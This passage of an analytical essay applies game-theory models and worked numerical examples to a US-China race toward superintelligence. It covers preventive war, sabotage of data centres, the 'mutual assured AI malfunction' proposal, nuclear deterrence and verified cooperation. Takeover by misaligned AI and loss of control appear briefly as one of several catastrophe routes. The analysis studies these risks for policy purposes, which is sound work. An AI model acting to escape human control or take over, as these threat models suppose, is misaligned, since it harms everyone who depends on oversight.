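| Abraham and colleagues | Yes, but less often | No | It can make mutual restraint stable |
| Tan | No | No | It doesn't affect the decision to deploy |
| Roussel and colleagues | Yes, but less often | Yes, if it wins | It can make even one-sided restraint worthwhile |

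How much the winner gains also matters. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a mutual pause would be stable even with a fairly mild catastrophe if coming second were not much worse than winning. With *W* at 0.3, a state should pause alongside its rival for any *C* above zero. Abraham and colleagues add that a country might benefit from letting another make the expensive mistakes, which would further weaken the case for racing. Tan, by contrast, assumes that the loser would be dominated in every field.

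Models that allow only a choice between racing and pausing may also make restraint look harder than it is. In Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors' model, firms can adjust how much they spend on speed. A firm that can convincingly commit to a slower, safer approach puts less pressure on its competitors, so they slow down too, and all of them may benefit. In the RAND version of the prisoner's dilemma, a country does better to accelerate whatever the other does, so one side's restraint only gives the other a better chance of winning. Governments can adjust their spending by degrees, so the model of firms is more realistic on this point, but governments may find it harder than firms to prove that they have slowed down.

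The two governments may also disagree about how large the shared danger is. In the RAND example, one might put the shared cost at 25 while the other puts it at 10. The less worried government then accelerates whatever its rival does. The more worried one can see this, and it does better to accelerate too, with an expected payoff of 35 instead of 19. One government that takes the danger lightly is therefore enough to start a race that the other would have avoided, so a worried government may gain more from changing its rival's estimate of the danger than from acting on its own.

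## Could an AI race lead one state to attack another?

A state that is losing an AI race could try to stop its rival by sabotaging the rival's programme or going to war. A state launches a *preventive attack* to keep a rival from becoming stronger, and a *pre-emptive attack* because it believes the rival is about to strike. Pre-emptive attacks happen in severe crises, but an AI race could give a state a reason for a preventive attack even when there is no crisis and the rival has no plans to attack.

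### Why a promise of restraint may not keep the peace

War destroys lives and wealth, so two states could both do better by agreeing beforehand on roughly the division that a war would produce. In his 1995 article "Rationalist Explanations for War", the political scientist James Fearon identified the *commitment problem* as one reason they sometimes fail to agree. A rising state can promise not to exploit its future strength, but once it is stronger, nothing forces it to keep the promise. A declining state that foresees this may prefer to fight while its chances are still good.

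Suppose two states divide a prize worth 1 each year, and the winner of a war would keep all of it for good. The rising state would win a war with probability *p*₁ this year and *p*₂ from next year on. War lowers the declining state's payoff by *c*, and δ is the weight that state gives to next year compared with this one. Fighting now is worth (1 − *p*₁)/(1 − δ) − *c* to the declining state.

If it waits, the most it can get this year is the whole prize, worth 1. Next year the rising state will offer only as much as the declining state could then get by fighting, which is (1 − *p*₂)/(1 − δ) − *c*. The declining state therefore attacks now if

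δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)²

Suppose δ is 0.9, *c* is 2, and the rising state's chance of winning goes from 40% now to 70% next year. Fighting now is worth 4 to the declining state, and fighting next year would be worth only 1. Waiting is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 1, or 1.9, so the declining state attacks. Both states would do better if the rising state could commit to giving the declining state 45% of the prize every year, which would be worth 4.5 to the declining state. But both know that from next year the rising state could cut that share to 10% without provoking a war.

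The speed of the change matters as much as its size. The next table spreads the same rise, from 40% to 70%, over different periods:

| Length of the shift | Share of the first year's prize needed to keep the peace | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 310% | War |
| 2 years | 175% | War |
| 3 years | 130% | War |
| 4 years | 108% | War |
| 5 years | 94% | Peace |
| 10 years | 67% | Peace |

If power shifts slowly, the rising state can compensate its rival for each year's loss of power by giving it a larger share of what the two states are competing for that year, but a fast shift would require the rising state to give up more than the total available.

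The prospect of a more damaging war can keep the peace even when power shifts quickly. In the example, if *c* is 5 or more, the declining state does at least as well by waiting, however fast its rival rises. This assumes that the most it can lose later is the whole prize. If it expects the stronger rival to destroy it next year, and values that outcome at −10, it would fight now for any *c* up to 14.

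AI could shift power quickly if AI systems took over AI research and improved themselves. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, expects a slower shift. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he assumes that AGI will not appear before the 2030s and that major economies and armed forces will then need more than a few years to absorb it. In another chapter, Sarah Kreps argues that a faster race could be safer because it would shorten the period in which neither side knows what the other can do. She may be right about miscalculation. But a faster race would also leave less time for the concessions that keep a declining state at peace, so her argument is strongest if AGI does not shift power much.

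### What would tempt a leader to attack

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out a framework for judging when such pressures lead to an attack. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quotes the framework's four variables in his newsletter (Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*):

| Variable | What would make an attack on an AGI programme more tempting |
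|---|---|
| The expected shift in power | Leaders expect explosive growth, decisive military advantages, rapid change and a lasting lead for whoever is first |
| How well preventive action would work | AGI depends on a few large, exposed data centres |
| What preventive action would cost | Leaders think they can use force without starting a general war |
| Whether conflict seems inevitable | Leaders expect a stronger rival to attack them or make extreme demands |

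Slow diffusion would reduce the first pressure, because a state that is behind would feel it had time to catch up. Dispersing, hardening and duplicating data centres would reduce the second and make an attack harder to carry out.

An example with invented numbers shows how the variables combine. A leader multiplies the chance that AGI would give the rival a decisive advantage by the chance that the rival would exploit it. The result, *u*, is the chance that waiting ends in domination. An attack prevents this with probability *s* and starts a general war with probability *r*. If the leader considers a general war as bad as domination, attacking is worthwhile when

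*r* < *su*/[1 − (1 − *s*)*u*]

| The leader's view | AGI would be decisive | Rival would exploit it | Attack would work | Largest risk of general war worth running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is overrated | 10% | 50% | 40% | 2% |
| AGI is decisive | 90% | 50% | 40% | 25% |
| AGI is decisive, rival is ruthless | 90% | 90% | 40% | 63% |
| The same, but data centres are dispersed | 90% | 90% | 10% | 30% |

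The first two leaders face the same rival with the same weapons, and differ only in their beliefs about a technology that doesn't exist yet. If the third leader thought a general war would be twice as bad as domination, the largest acceptable risk would fall from 63% to 21%.

Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios and judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. This is plausible, since a leader would have to hold several alarming beliefs at once for an attack to seem sensible. But a low probability can still matter when a state compares strategic options. A 0.2% annual chance of preventive war would be low by most standards, yet it would outweigh the difference of 0.16 percentage points a year that settled the choice between silos and submarines.

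*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* finds that a state is relatively more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one, and another version of the paper reports the same result. Fearon's model suggests this is because a state with a monopoly becomes the declining state as soon as a rival starts to catch up. The state would also know from experience what AGI can do, and might have better means of attack.

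### How far beliefs decide the matter

Clark concludes that future conflict over AI probably depends on whether national leaders come to believe in powerful AI. He sees a trap for anyone who advises governments, because telling leaders how much AGI could change the world may also give them a reason to attack. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes the related argument that an assumption used to support a US race, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, also gives the other side a reason to fight rather than lose.

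Strong belief can also lead to cooperation. Katzke and Futerman also assume that states put survival first, and they conclude that cooperating to control superintelligence is the better choice for both states. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* suggests that uncertainty about what AGI will do might make the pressure to attack especially strong, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks against a danger they can't measure.

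Mueller stresses that a leader with a motive to attack must also decide that force is a good way to deal with the problem, and China's leaders might not. They could let American companies reach AGI first, copy the results, and expect to use the technology more effectively. In that case, attacking the American programme would destroy what they hoped to copy, so spying would serve them better. They might also doubt that the US government could control an AGI built by a private company.

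The last of the four variables can change through diplomacy. CNAS (2026) reports that prospects for talks on AI have improved since the American and Chinese leaders discussed the subject in Beijing in May 2026. But a state may attack AI facilities during a war about something else. Mueller gives a war over Taiwan as a possible example. During its conflict with the United States in March 2026, Iran struck Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates.

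### From sabotage to a first strike

Sabotage is an easier way to hold a rival back than war, and both sides can do it. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the race between the United States and China as a series of games, adding one complication at a time. In the first game, a single-round prisoner's dilemma, the two economies grow fastest if both sides cooperate, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated play and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes, and finds that each addition makes the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible in the last version, where the shared dangers of misuse, misalignment (AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend) and the spread of AGI accumulate.

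The payoffs below are invented, but they reproduce the main steps:

| Game | Both cooperate | One side sabotages (saboteur / victim) | Both sabotage | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single round | 10 | 12 / 2 | 4 | Both sabotage |
| Wonder weapons | 10 | 20 / −6 | 4 | Both sabotage |
| Wonder weapons, shared loss of 5 | 10 | 15 / −11 | −1 | Both sabotage |
| Wonder weapons, shared loss of 12 | 10 | 8 / −18 | −8 | Both cooperate, or both sabotage |

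In the first game, a side gains 2 by sabotaging a cooperative rival and loses 2 if it cooperates while the rival sabotages. Wonder weapons raise both the gain and the loss to 10. The equilibrium stays the same, but an agreement needs much stronger penalties to hold.

Repeated play makes matters worse, even though the prospect of future rounds usually helps rivals cooperate. If each side threatens to answer sabotage with sabotage in every later round, cooperation can last when the chance of another round after each one is at least 25% in the first game and 63% in the second. But these figures assume that the victim can still retaliate. If a wonder weapon lets the winner collect 20 in every later round, no threat of future punishment will restrain the winner. Abraham and colleagues found something similar when AGI was close.

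When pre-emptive strikes are possible, a state may attack because it fears being attacked, as Ellsberg described. Suppose a state gets 0 if it strikes while its rival waits, −20 if it is struck while waiting, and −10 if both strike at once. If the two sides are cooperating, each gets 10 when both wait, and a state should strike if it thinks there is more than a 50% chance that its rival will. If they are already sabotaging each other, each gets only 4 when both wait, and the threshold drops to 29%. Sabotage can therefore make open war more likely even if no act of sabotage escalates.

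As in Abraham and colleagues' model, a large enough shared loss makes restraint possible but not certain. Here the loss must exceed the gain from cheating, which is 10 with wonder weapons and 2 without them. Two states that have been attacking each other's programmes could recognise the danger and still be unable to stop.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose using the threat of sabotage to keep the peace. They expect that if one state aggressively tries to dominate AI, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after the "mutual assured destruction" of nuclear deterrence.

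Despite its name, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) works differently from nuclear deterrence. A nuclear state deters attack by threatening to retaliate, whereas under MAIM a state disables a rival's AI project because the project itself looks threatening, much as the United States has acted against Iran's nuclear programme. For this reason, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reject criticism that judges MAIM by the conditions for nuclear deterrence. They say that MAIM doesn't need retaliation, and that the prospect of sabotage can deter a state even if it wouldn't know who was responsible.

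MAIM combines a prediction that great powers will threaten or sabotage a rival that gets close to superintelligence with a recommendation for making this more orderly. Under the recommendation, governments would discuss their limits, allow inspections, start with mild measures and avoid drastic steps to make their own projects immune. Hendrycks and Khoja answer many objections by saying that critics are really complaining about the race. If intelligence is poor and breakthroughs come suddenly, states may attack too early whether or not anyone recommends MAIM. That is a fair defence of the prediction, but justifying the recommendation requires showing that threats of sabotage would make such a race safer.

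In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), breaks the prediction into three claims and gives each a probability, taking the United States as the leader:

| Claim | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China expects near-total loss of power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | About 70% |
| If so, China's attacks delay American AI development by at least six months | About 60% |
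| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | About 60% |

Multiplying the figures gives about 25%. Raising each by ten points gives 39%, and lowering each by ten points gives 15%. The second claim requires actual attacks, so a threat that stopped the United States without sabotage would not count, although that would be MAIM's greatest success.

The same figures also imply about a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China's attacks cause a delay and the United States refuses to back down. This outcome need not lead to war, since the United States might rebuild, or reply in kind and stop there. But it is much of the competitive risk that the threat is supposed to control, and by Delaney's estimates it is about two-thirds as likely as success.

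### Can each side see what the other is doing?

A state can't stop a project it doesn't know about, and it may attack a harmless one by mistake. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a RAND commentary on the proposal, warns of premature attacks based on poor intelligence. Radar alarms in a nuclear crisis pose the same problem. If there is a 5% chance that a rival has begun a bid for superintelligence, and an intelligence agency would detect a real bid 80% of the time but raise a false alarm 10% of the time when there was none, only about 30% of its warnings would be right.

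Hendrycks and Khoja hope that inspections and other verification will reduce such errors. They expect the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to accept these measures. Delaney thinks China can follow American projects through espionage, but points out that seeing a project is easier than predicting its effects. Influential people in China also seem more doubtful than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If the doubters are wrong, China may watch the right projects and still react too late.

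David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that a rival might not have time to respond, because AI systems could reach superintelligence within days or weeks of taking over AI research. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put this at months to years, and that governments could agree to act on earlier warning signs if those projections proved too optimistic. This fallback is sensible, but earlier signs are less certain, so acting on them would mean more false alarms.

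### Would sabotage work, and would it deter?

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that advanced AI projects are currently easy to disrupt. They depend on enormous data centres, fragile supply chains and companies with weak security, and protecting them would take time that a developer in a race doesn't want to lose. Delaney mostly agrees, but notes that a determined government could move the work into hardened underground sites or spread it across many places.

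Even effective sabotage may not deter a state from pursuing superintelligence. Rehman and colleagues object that a state loses about as much by halting its programme under threat as by having a rival destroy the programme, so it may as well keep going. Abecassis likewise thinks that an attack would not harm a dedicated state enough to deter it. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a state, the programme costs 20 and giving up is worth 0. The state should carry on unless sabotage has more than an 80% chance of success. But if it could instead develop AI slowly alongside its rival, and valued this at 30, it should change course once that chance exceeded 50%.

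Hendrycks and Khoja's reply is consistent with this. They want governments to threaten especially risky methods, such as fully automated AI research, rather than all progress, which leaves the rival other methods to switch to. They add that threats would be useful even against a state that refused to stop, because it would have to spend money on protection and would reveal its intentions by doing so. The claim about intentions is less convincing, because a state that hardens its data centres may be preparing to dominate its rivals or may fear the attacks they have threatened. A rival's missile build-up is weak evidence of aggression for the same reason.

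MAIM conflicts directly with the preventive-attack framework because it relies on keeping AI projects vulnerable, while Burdette and Demelash recommend making them resilient so that an attack looks less worthwhile. In the example of the ruthless rival, resilience cut the risk of general war that an attacker would accept from 63% to 30%. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, build a whole strategy on resilience. But if a rival sees hardening as the start of a bid for dominance, the most dangerous moment may come before the hardening is finished.

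### Are the limits clear, and would the fighting stay limited?

Unlike a missile launch, the automation of AI research can be gradual. Delaney describes how a leader could enlarge its projects in small steps, none of which gives the rival a clear reason to act. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a *red line*, a limit whose crossing would justify sabotage, at the point where large numbers of AI systems design the next generation without human help. They add that deterrence doesn't always need exact limits. The United States has never said precisely which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has taken down its power grid.

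The comparison supports leaving it unclear how a state would respond to an act, but it is less helpful when the act is hard to recognise. Everyone would notice if the American grid failed, but a rival might spend months arguing over whether humans still direct a laboratory's research.

Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that the first mild acts of sabotage could show where the limit lies. This depends on the victim interpreting them correctly, and two governments may disagree about how escalatory an act is. A state that suffers an unexplained failure might think it was an accident and carry on, or blame the wrong country. Mueller notes that hidden attacks also weaken the threat of punishment, because the victim may not know whom to punish. Secrecy therefore makes each act easier to commit and harder to interpret, though it does not weaken MAIM as a threat.

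The danger of retaliation may also stop a state from carrying out its threat. Delaney thinks that strikes on American soil could bring fierce retaliation, especially if the United States had publicly promised it. Delaney also thinks that AI facilities are so closely tied to the economy and the armed forces that an attack could seem more hostile than the attacker intended. Cyberattacks are already common between rivals and would carry less risk, but they might not delay a rival enough. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves accept that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models.

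Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage would be self-defence. Each government could sincerely believe the view that suits it, which is a reason to expect retaliation for sabotage. Mazarr argues that these dangers call for a different approach, and *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats.

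### Would AI overturn nuclear deterrence?

The argument for sabotage assumes that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate even a nuclear-armed rival. Fearon doubts this in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues. To cancel the effect of a rival's nuclear weapons, AI would have to enable either a first strike that destroyed them all or a nearly perfect defence against them.

A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at almost the same time. If the target has 100 weapons and the attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, there is about a 63% chance that at least one survives. At 99.9%, the chance is still about 10%. However good its computers were, the attacker could not be sure of its success rate, because it could not rehearse the attack under real conditions.

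The target could also respond. Fearon suggests that it could use more decoys, separate its command systems more tightly from outside networks, and make its attack plans depend on random choices that no AI could predict. A state could similarly get around missile defences by delivering nuclear weapons in other ways. Russia, for example, has been developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it is concerned about American missile defences.

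Fearon also argues that economic growth would give a state less power over a nuclear-armed opponent than people assume. North Korea has a tiny economy compared with its opponents, but its nuclear forces make it very hard to invade, and the United States has had little success in coercing it. He compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction rather than a wrestling match, because the result depends largely on which side will accept the greater risk of nuclear war. A state that cares more about the issue can therefore hold out against a stronger one.

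If he is right, the commitment problem is much less severe. A nuclear state that falls behind in AI can still protect its survival and has less to fear from waiting, and it would lose more in a nuclear war than it could hope to save. Delaney gives the same consideration as one reason to doubt that China would fear a total loss of power.

Hendrycks and Khoja think superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. Fearon replies to such arguments that people can't discuss policy sensibly if they may credit AI with any ability at all. He concedes that he has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders. His case is strongest for well-protected forces whose owners have time to adapt, and weaker when one side has become better at finding and hitting the other's weapons and the other hasn't yet responded. He thinks a planned first strike would be unlikely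 even then, but that mutual fear in an intense crisis would be a more serious danger.

Mueller's emphasis on beliefs applies here too. A leader who wrongly thinks a rival is about to neutralise his nuclear forces has the same reason to attack as one who is right. Fearon's reasons could reduce the danger if governments found them convincing. Governments could also follow his advice to protect their forces without first settling what AI will be able to do.

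Nuclear weapons give no protection against loss of control, on which Fearon says he has no considered view. If a rival lost control of a superintelligence, a state could not deter the AI as it deters a government. A state that feared this outcome might attack the project even if it did not fear the rival itself. Hendrycks and Khoja think that a country's own allies would be gravely concerned too. The attack would be meant to reduce the direct risk from the rival's programme, but it would add to the competitive risk for both states.

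## Does counting the risk of war change which AI strategy looks best?

A government that fears a rival's AI programme can attack it, race to develop the technology first, hold back its own programme, or agree with the rival on limits that both sides can check. It can also prepare the country to withstand shocks, however fast AI advances.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe three ways for a race to end badly. The rival may win, the race may lead to war, or humans may lose control of the AI. Loss of control is the main direct risk, and war is the main competitive risk. Defeat is the danger that racing is supposed to remove. A rough comparison of the four strategies looks like this:

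| Strategy | Direct risk | Competitive risk | Risk of falling behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | High, because haste leaves less time for safety work | High, because the rival may attack or take more risks to keep up | Lower, but only one side can win |
| Hold back alone | Lower at home, but the rival's programme can still go wrong | Lower at first, because the rival has less to fear | High if the rival races |
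| Cooperate under verification | Low if both sides comply | Low unless one side suspects the other of cheating | Depends on whether the rival can cheat unnoticed |
| Prepare for shocks | Depends mostly on the pace of development | Lower if an attack would achieve little | Depends mostly on the pace of development |

A race can raise the risk of war even if nobody plans to bomb a data centre. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments may reach different conclusions about who is stronger. Suppose each thinks it has a 60% chance of winning a war over some prize, but would lose the equivalent of 5% of the prize's value by fighting. Each will then demand at least 55% of the prize in any settlement, and no settlement can satisfy both because their demands add up to 110%. Taiwan is an obvious place for such a dispute, since it makes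 a large share of the world's advanced chips.

### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the best-known argument for speed in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to give its owner a military advantage comparable only to that of nuclear weapons. If an authoritarian state got it first, it could dominate other states and use the technology to control its own people. Unlike most lost wars, this defeat might be permanent. A government that believes this should accept considerable danger to avoid coming second.

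Aschenbrenner also sees a lead as a source of safety. Rendall and colleagues quote his argument that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". A state that is a year ahead, unlike one that is two weeks ahead, can spend six months on safety and still finish first. He hoped that the United States would use its lead to negotiate an international safety regime.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives three more arguments for speed but rejects their conclusion. The first is that the benefits of AGI, such as cures for diseases, would arrive sooner. The second is that safety researchers may need more capable systems to study, and could use those systems as assistants. The third is that if AI begins to speed up AI research, whoever is ahead at that point may soon be far ahead.

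Speed might even make war less likely if it shortens the period of uncertainty about each side's capabilities, as Sarah Kreps argues in her chapter in Kreps and colleagues. If the risk of war during that period is 1% a year, cutting the period from ten years to four lowers the total risk from 9.6% to 3.9%. The four-year race would still be safer than the ten-year one if its annual risk were higher, as long as it stayed below about 2.5%. Rendall and colleagues also cite her chapter, among other work, for the possibility that AGI would be less prone than people to the emotions and biases that lead to miscalculation.

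Katzke and Futerman oppose racing, but they give an example in which a government could reasonably choose it. Suppose the United States is close to building superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control if it goes ahead, and a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if it stops. It considers that second outcome equally bad whether or not China keeps control. A government that puts national survival first will therefore go ahead, even though doing so endangers humanity.

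The example leaves out war. If going ahead also carries a chance *w* of an equally terrible war, the total risk is 1 − 0.9(1 − *w*), which passes 20% when *w* is about 11%. Above that level, the same government should stop. (This assumes that stopping carries no risk of war, so the real threshold would be somewhat higher.)

Rendall and colleagues accept that Aschenbrenner's fear of permanent totalitarian rule is reasonable, but they doubt his plan. It requires the United States to reach superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack, then either frighten China into accepting a safety regime or disarm it and overthrow its government with tolerable losses. The United States must also want a safety regime, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration does. A lead gives a government time for safety work, but the government may never use that time if it fears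 losing the lead.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman think the case for racing needs two assumptions. The first is that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage to the state that built it. The second is that governments understand this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman don't defend either assumption, but they argue that anyone who accepts both should expect a race to be extremely dangerous.

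The first danger is war, because a rival that understands what superintelligence can do has a strong reason to stop the project. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways to avoid this:

- The rival might not understand what is at stake. But then it would not be racing, and there would be no need to beat it.
- The project might stay secret. But a project this large needs huge data centres, a great deal of electricity and many researchers.
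- The rival might expect to win. But that means a very close race, with no spare time for safety.

The leader may also lose its lead if the rival can steal its research, but security good enough to prevent theft gives the rival more reason to attack.

A state that avoids war then risks losing control of its AI. To give the state a decisive advantage, the new system would have to be far ahead of every other AI system and every army. Katzke and Futerman think such a lead is likely only if AI improves extremely quickly, which would leave little time to develop new ways of controlling it. Losing control would also do more harm, because a system that could defeat any army would be very hard to stop.

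The third danger is that an American victory might destroy the democracy it was supposed to protect, because the few people who controlled a superintelligence would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. Katzke and Futerman add that a project built quickly and in secret would leave the public little say over who those people were.

The argument works well against someone who holds the first assumption in its strongest form. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that it is weaker against a government that wants better AI for ordinary military and economic reasons, and they distinguish a race to superintelligence from the pursuit of a general technological lead. But a rival may not be able to tell which of the two a government is pursuing.

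The trap also doesn't prove that cooperation is safe. If superintelligence gives decisive power, a state has a strong motive to cheat. Katzke and Futerman reply that both sides would rather avoid these dangers, which makes the race a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. (Their printed table can also be read with the 2 and 0 swapped, but that reading doesn't fit their explanation.) With these values, a state should hold back unless it thinks its rival is more than 89% likely to race.

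That high threshold comes from valuing a solo victory at only 2. Someone who agreed with Aschenbrenner might value a solo victory at 9 and mutual racing at 4, which would lower the threshold to 20%. The game would still be a trust dilemma, but cooperation would need very good verification.

### Which numbers in the decision matrices matter

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make their case by changing the payoffs in a simple game one at a time. Each of two states races or holds back, and a higher number means a better outcome:

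| Version | Both hold back | Racing alone | Holding back alone | Both race | When is racing better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The view of those who favour racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | Always |
| 2. Racing is more dangerous | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | Always |
| 3. Winning is worth less | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | If the rival races; otherwise equal |
| 4. Cooperation brings extra gains | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Only if the rival races |

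Version 1 is a prisoner's dilemma. A state gets 4 instead of 3 by racing against a rival that holds back, and 2 instead of 0 by racing against one that races. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back.

In version 2, the value of a mutual race falls to 1. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five routes to catastrophe: takeover by misaligned AI, misuse of AI that works as intended, preventive war, a build-up of smaller disruptions, and a gradual transfer of power to machines. Technical work on alignment directly addresses only the first. Preventing the others also requires laws, treaties and changes in institutions, which take time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also mention nuclear instability, since AI could help find hidden missiles and submarines or shorten the time leaders have to decide.

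They also answer the argument that safety research needs advanced systems. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of AI before the next replaces it, and a government in a race may ignore their warnings anyway. This is a good answer if the amount of safety work depends mainly on time, but it would be weaker if a race also brought much more money and many more people into safety.

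Version 3 lowers the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 because a small lead may not be enough to dominate a rival. The rival could also steal the leader's models, or sabotage or attack its data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a sudden burst of progress would make loss of control more likely, which would leave nobody with an advantage.

In version 4, the payoff for mutual restraint rises from 3 to 5, because states that cooperate can share safety research, agree on tests and reduce tension. Racing is now the worse choice against a rival that holds back, so the game is a trust dilemma.

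The conclusion depends on the last change. Version 2 leaves the best choice unchanged. In version 3, racing is never worse than holding back and is sometimes better, so a cautious government would still race. But if the payoff for mutual restraint rose to 5 in version 1, with nothing else changed, the game would already be a trust dilemma, because mutual restraint would be better than the 4 a government gets by racing while its rival holds back.

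The other two changes affect how much trust a state needs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend the numbers only as a ranking, but treating them as real values shows the effect. If only the value of mutual restraint changes, a state should hold back when it thinks the chance of its rival racing is below one third. Also lowering the value of a mutual race raises that limit to one half, and then lowering the value of racing while the rival holds back raises it to two thirds.

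The gain from 3 to 5 comes from active cooperation. Two states that slowed down separately, without sharing research or checking on each other, would gain less. The matrices therefore support an agreement more than they support holding back alone, which is still worth 0 if the rival races.

The risk of war lowers the payoffs from a mutual race and from racing alone, but only the lower payoff from racing alone can change the type of game. If the danger of a preventive attack brought a lone racer's payoff below 3, version 2 would become a trust dilemma even without any extra gains from cooperation. A government that wants to know whether the risk of war changes its best choice should therefore ask what its rival would do if it saw that government racing alone.

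Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. They consider such certainty unrealistic, partly because racing makes a rival more likely to race too. They also note that human extinction might be much worse than domination by a rival. A mutual race could then be worth less than 0. But holding back would help only if it made extinction less likely, which depends on what the rival's programme does in the meantime.

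### When racing and cooperating are equally risky

Suppose a state is ahead of its rival and can either race or sign an agreement with inspections. To make the dangers comparable, this example counts war, loss of control and domination by the rival as equally bad for now.

If the state races, there is a chance *w* of war. If it avoids war, it has a 10% chance of losing control of its AI. If it avoids that too, the rival still has a 10% chance of winning. The total risk from racing is

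1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × (1 − *w*) = 0.19 + 0.81*w*

If the state signs the agreement and the rival complies, the risk of catastrophe is 5%. If the rival cheats, the risk is 80%, made up of 60 points for domination by the rival and 20 for war or loss of control. When the chance of cheating is *q*, the total risk from cooperating is

0.05(1 − *q*) + 0.8*q* = 0.05 + 0.75*q*

The two strategies are equally risky when *w* = (0.75*q* − 0.14)/0.81. Above that value, the state does better to cooperate. The last column repeats the calculation for a government that considers domination by the rival only half as bad as war or loss of control:

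| Chance that the rival cheats | Risk from cooperating | Cooperate if the chance of war from racing is above | Same, if domination is half as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% | 20.0% | 1.2% | 0% |
| 30% | 27.5% | 10.5% | 4.7% |
| 40% | 35.0% | 19.8% | 9.9% |
| 50% | 42.5% | 29.0% | 15.2% |

A government that ignored the risk of war would race if it put the chance of its rival cheating above about 19%. If it thought racing carried a 10% chance of war, it would cooperate unless it put the chance of cheating above about 29%. Counting the risk of war therefore changes the choice only for governments whose estimates fall between those two figures.

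Holding back without an agreement is a similar gamble with worse odds. If the rival had an 80% chance of racing ahead, the state would face a 65% risk, and racing would be better unless it carried at least a 57% chance of war. But a state can make its rival's programme safer without slowing its own. Rendall and colleagues recall that during the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Methods for controlling AI could be worth sharing for the same reason, provided they didn't also help the rival build more powerful systems.

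Inspections can reduce the danger of being cheated as well as discourage cheating. If they revealed a breach early enough for the state to catch up, being cheated might carry a 40% risk instead of 80%. Cooperating with a rival that had a 40% chance of cheating would then be no riskier than racing, even if racing carried no chance of war. A negotiator may gain more from an agreement that reveals breaches quickly than from one with harsher penalties.

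Verification has often been the main obstacle to arms control. Katzke and Futerman draw on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that inspections must reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that they endanger the state being inspected. Control is easiest, according to later work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, when inspectors can tell military from civilian uses of a technology and when it isn't spread throughout the economy, but AI in general meets neither condition.

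Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would pass these tests, because it would need exceptionally large data centres and nobody would yet depend on the result. They are probably right that such a site would be hard to hide. But inspectors might not be able to tell what it was for, since companies also use very large data centres for commercial AI. Katzke and Futerman also concede that control would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power.

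They expect enforcement to matter little, because a rational state that trusts its rival has no reason to cheat. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the penalties would have to be very strong, and find few concrete proposals for them. Their caution seems wiser, since a government that highly values winning alone would still be tempted to cheat. An agreement between two states would also leave out everyone else. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, although few of those countries could afford to compete at the frontier.

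### Preparing for shocks

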